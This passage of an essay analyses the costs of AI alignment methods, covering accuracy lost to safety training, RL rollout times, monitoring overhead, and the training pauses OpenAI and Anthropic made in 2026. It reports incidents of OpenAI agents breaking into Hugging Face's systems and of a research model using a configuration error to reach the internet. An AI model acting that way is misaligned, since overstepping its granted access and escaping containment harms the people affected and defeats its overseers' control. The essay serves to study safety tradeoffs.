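| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% | – |
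| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% | – |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% | 2.0 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, leaving it less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. Training on SafeChain took 47% longer but lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Each run used about two GPU-hours or less, so the difference in accuracy matters far more to the choice than the difference in training time.

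But the datasets didn't make the model equally safe. After training on SafeChain, it still answered almost a third of harmful requests, so SafeChain's advantage in accuracy may come partly from changing the model less. Results on a second model fit this explanation. SafeChain lowered its accuracy on the science test by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

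Leike's performance tax measures such losses by the extra inference compute needed to make up for them, which puts them in the same units as other costs. If a model always needs the better of two answers, the tax is 100%. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also assigns a 40% tax to a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By the method used in the first example, that tax should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

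The conversion gives a rough minimum tax for the losses that Huang and colleagues found. It assumes that a checker spots every wrong answer, every question is equally hard, and a retry takes as much compute as a first attempt. The SafeChain model has to recover 7.1 correct answers per 100 questions, and each retry succeeds 56.3% of the time, so it needs about 13 retries, a tax of 13%. The DirectRefusal model has to recover 30.9 answers with retries that succeed 32.5% of the time, so it needs about 95 retries.

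The real taxes would probably be higher. Some questions are much harder than others, so a model is less likely to succeed when it retries a question it has already failed. Many tasks also lack a perfect checker. A model might not regain its old performance however many times it retries.

This tax applies every time someone uses the model. Suppose pretraining and capability RL cost 100 units each, and serving the model over its lifetime costs another 200. A 13% performance tax then costs about 25 units, and a 95% tax costs 190. Doubling the cost of all the RL would add 100. An expensive training method can therefore be cheaper overall if it avoids a large performance loss.

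Some newer methods use more training to protect the model's abilities. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) fine-tunes a reasoning model to think about safety, then trains it with RL on examples selected for moderate difficulty, using several automatic checks as graders. Other methods change the data or limit which parameters can change. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance. Shorter isn't always better, though, since DirectRefusal's fixed thoughts were very short and did the most damage.

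It is unclear whether larger models would lose as much. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical theory that treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activity. The tax rate, τ, measures how much the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If training can shift the model's activity by at most B, the largest safety gain without any loss of capability is

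B × √(1 − τ)

With a τ of 0.36, for example, developers could get 80% of the maximum safety gain without losing any capability. Young divides τ into two parts. One comes from unrelated features that overlap because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart. This part shrinks as models get larger, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. The other comes from a real connection in the data between safety and a capability, and it remains at any model size.

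The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to simple directions. Young suggests testing this by measuring the tax on each task in models of different sizes. If the tax keeps falling as models grow, it may be very small for the largest ones. More scale won't help with a tax that levels off, so developers would have to change what they train the model to do.

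## Should a lost lead be measured in compute, money or time?

Hubinger's test is about keeping a lead, and a lead is an amount of time. Compute is easier to count, but it is a good proxy for time only when a team has a fixed number of chips and nothing else delays its work.

Suppose a training run takes ten weeks on all the chips a team has. At the same efficiency, a method that needs 20% more compute takes twelve weeks. If the team can rent 20% more chips, the run still takes ten weeks and costs more. But if the team is waiting for a person's judgement or a slow piece of software, more chips won't help, and a FLOP count won't include the delay.

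### Why RL is slow

In RL, each batch of attempts should come from the latest version of the model, so attempts and updates must alternate. More chips let a developer run more attempts at once, but they do much less to shorten a single attempt, because the model still generates tokens one after another.

The slides Lambert presented in November 2026 include Microsoft AI's median rollout times for eight kinds of task. The table shows seven of them, with the time 1,000 updates would take if each had to wait for one median rollout.

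| Task | Median rollout | Rounds of action and response | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 | 1.4 days |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 | 5 days |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 | 8 days |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 | 24 days |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 | 35 days |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 | 40 days |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 | 65 days |

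If every update had to wait for the slowest rollout in its batch, the times would be even longer. Developers avoid much of this wait by generating rollouts continuously, as in the faster arrangement that Khatri and colleagues tested. Some rollouts then come from a model that is several updates out of date. If training still works with rollouts that began eight updates earlier, the minimum for software engineering falls from 65 days to about 8.

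An alignment method can therefore add a lot of compute but little time, or the reverse. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the judge voted eight times on each exchange. Eight votes take eight times as much compute as one, but they can run at once. A critique can't start until the solution is finished, so if each takes 7 minutes, the developer waits 14 minutes however many chips it has. If every update had to wait a day for a human judge's answer, 1,000 updates would take nearly three years.

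Monitoring can also delay a run without adding much compute. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Five unnecessary one-day pauses would add five days to a run but almost nothing to its FLOP count.

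### Getting a method to work

InstructGPT is the best evidence that compute can be a poor measure of delay. Its fine-tuning and RL together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, so if pretraining took 100 days, they would take less than two days on the same chips at the same efficiency. Yet the whole alignment process took about nine months, according to Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

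Most of that time must have gone to other work, such as collecting data, writing software and debugging each step. Later, reusing data and code shortened the process to about three months.

Leike doesn't expect this saving to last. He argues that at some point the same techniques won't align more capable models, so speeding up the existing process won't shorten the next one. Tasks that people struggle to evaluate will need AI-assisted evaluation, and developers were still building the infrastructure for that when he wrote. A team that switches to a new method may therefore take closer to nine months than three, even if the new method needs little compute.

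Experiments are a large part of the difference. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If an alignment method had the same ratio of experiments to final training, a final stage that used 5 units of compute would require about 47 units of experiments beforehand. That ratio is an average for a whole company, and a familiar method would need fewer experiments.

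How long the trials take depends on whether they can run side by side. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a method, and each test occupies a twentieth of its chips for three days. If the tests are independent, the team can run all of them in three days. If each test depends on the result of the one before, they use the same compute but take 60 days.

Research also tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between experiments. A count of operations therefore understates both how much experiments cost and how long they occupy the hardware.

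A team that copies a working method can skip much of this. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. The evidence is mixed. Of two followers, MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI did, while Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If the saving is real, the first company to develop an alignment method bears much more of the cost and delay than companies that adopt it later.

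A company can spend money to recover some of the lost time. If the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT supplied all 20,000 hours of its human feedback, each worked about 500 hours, or about twelve weeks full-time. Eighty contractors could have done it in about six weeks for the same total pay. This is harder when the work needs specialists, because doubling the pay doesn't double the number of people who can judge a difficult proof or a biology experiment.

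Training environments are easier to buy. At the price Kourabi and Patel report, a hundred imitation websites cost as much as renting 10,000 chips for about four days at $2 an hour each. For a large developer, the time it takes to build and debug an unusual environment is probably a bigger problem than the price. For instance, nobody sells the kind of environment that RL with transparency tools needs, in which honesty and cooperation are useful strategies.

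### OpenAI's pauses

Two companies delayed training in 2026 for the sake of safety, which gives some idea of how much delay a leading developer will accept.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs.

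OpenAI had another reason besides the hacking incident. In early August, it found evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns. Many Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

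OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts estimated the compute for investigating the hack alone cost $4–15 million. Even $15 million is only 0.3% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, while two weeks is almost 4% of a year. The pause itself added no FLOP to any training run. It could still have been expensive if the chips stood idle, since 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $67 million over two weeks. But other research and product work continued, so OpenAI could have used many of the chips for something else.

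The fate of the largest RL run is less clear. OpenAI was training its most capable models again by September, but that month it had to stop a second time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger defences in place when frontier training resumed. They include an offline environment for training and testing, and OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out of it.

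The training that resumed probably included the run from August, perhaps in a different form. If that run was on hold for the whole period, it started at least nine weeks late.

Any company training models with these abilities needs secure systems, whichever alignment method it uses, so the delay doesn't favour one method over another. But the delay puts OpenAI behind a rival that takes less care.

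### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain its parameters. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

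Anthropic had no obligation to do this. In February, it had dropped an earlier commitment to pause training, according to Axios. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

But a six-week delay to pretraining may set a company back by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI could speed up AI research. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

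The forecast assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic can keep running experiments and post-training its existing models, and when pretraining starts in January, it can use what its researchers have learned since November. The later run should therefore produce a better model than the earlier one would have. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since a company that had just finished pretraining might spend those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work.

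How long a pause delays AI progress depends heavily on which activity stops, as the same group's forecasts for a different policy show. Amodei proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects that if companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

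Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. So a two-week wait repeated for every model has a much larger effect than a single six-week delay to pretraining. The effect is still limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

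These forecasts estimate when certain abilities will arrive, not which company will have them first, so they don't measure a lost lead. Anthropic's research might fall only a few days behind while its next model still reaches customers six weeks late. Leike notes that a company loses revenue for each day of delay if customers would have paid to use the model. Hubinger's test leaves open whether the lead is in research or in products, and an alignment method could use up one without much affecting the other.

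### How much of a lead does an overhead use?

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has a reason to emphasise his own company's sacrifice, but the figures are still useful to compare with the delay a training method causes.

The table starts with a ten-week RL run on fixed hardware and uses three months for "a few months". The other assumptions are that the extra weeks delay the whole project and that the rival has no such overhead.

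| Extra compute for the run | Extra time | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half a week | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 5 weeks | 38% | 19% | 10% |
| 100% | 10 weeks | 77% | 38% | 19% |
| 225% | 22.5 weeks | 173% | 87% | 43% |

The last row is based on the rough estimate that debate with one critique takes 3.25 times as much compute as RL graded by a program. On fixed hardware, the extra compute would use up a team's whole lead over another American company, but less than half of a 12-month lead over a Chinese one. OpenAI's monitoring would fall between the first two rows, since it adds roughly 5–17% to an RL run, depending on how much of the run is generation.

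A lead of a few months is close to the upper limit, and two companies can also be level. A company with no lead falls behind if it accepts any overhead that its rivals don't. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If he is right, the leading companies have far too little time to make the risks that small, whichever training method they choose.

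A company can also avoid delaying its final run by taking chips from its experiments. Suppose compute limits its research, and final runs use 10 of every 100 units of research compute. If oversight adds 20% to the compute for final runs alone, it takes 2 more units and slows the whole programme by about 2%, or a week a year. If half of the other 90 units need the same oversight, the overhead rises to 11 units and the company loses about five weeks a year. That is nearly as long as Anthropic's delay, and it would recur every year.
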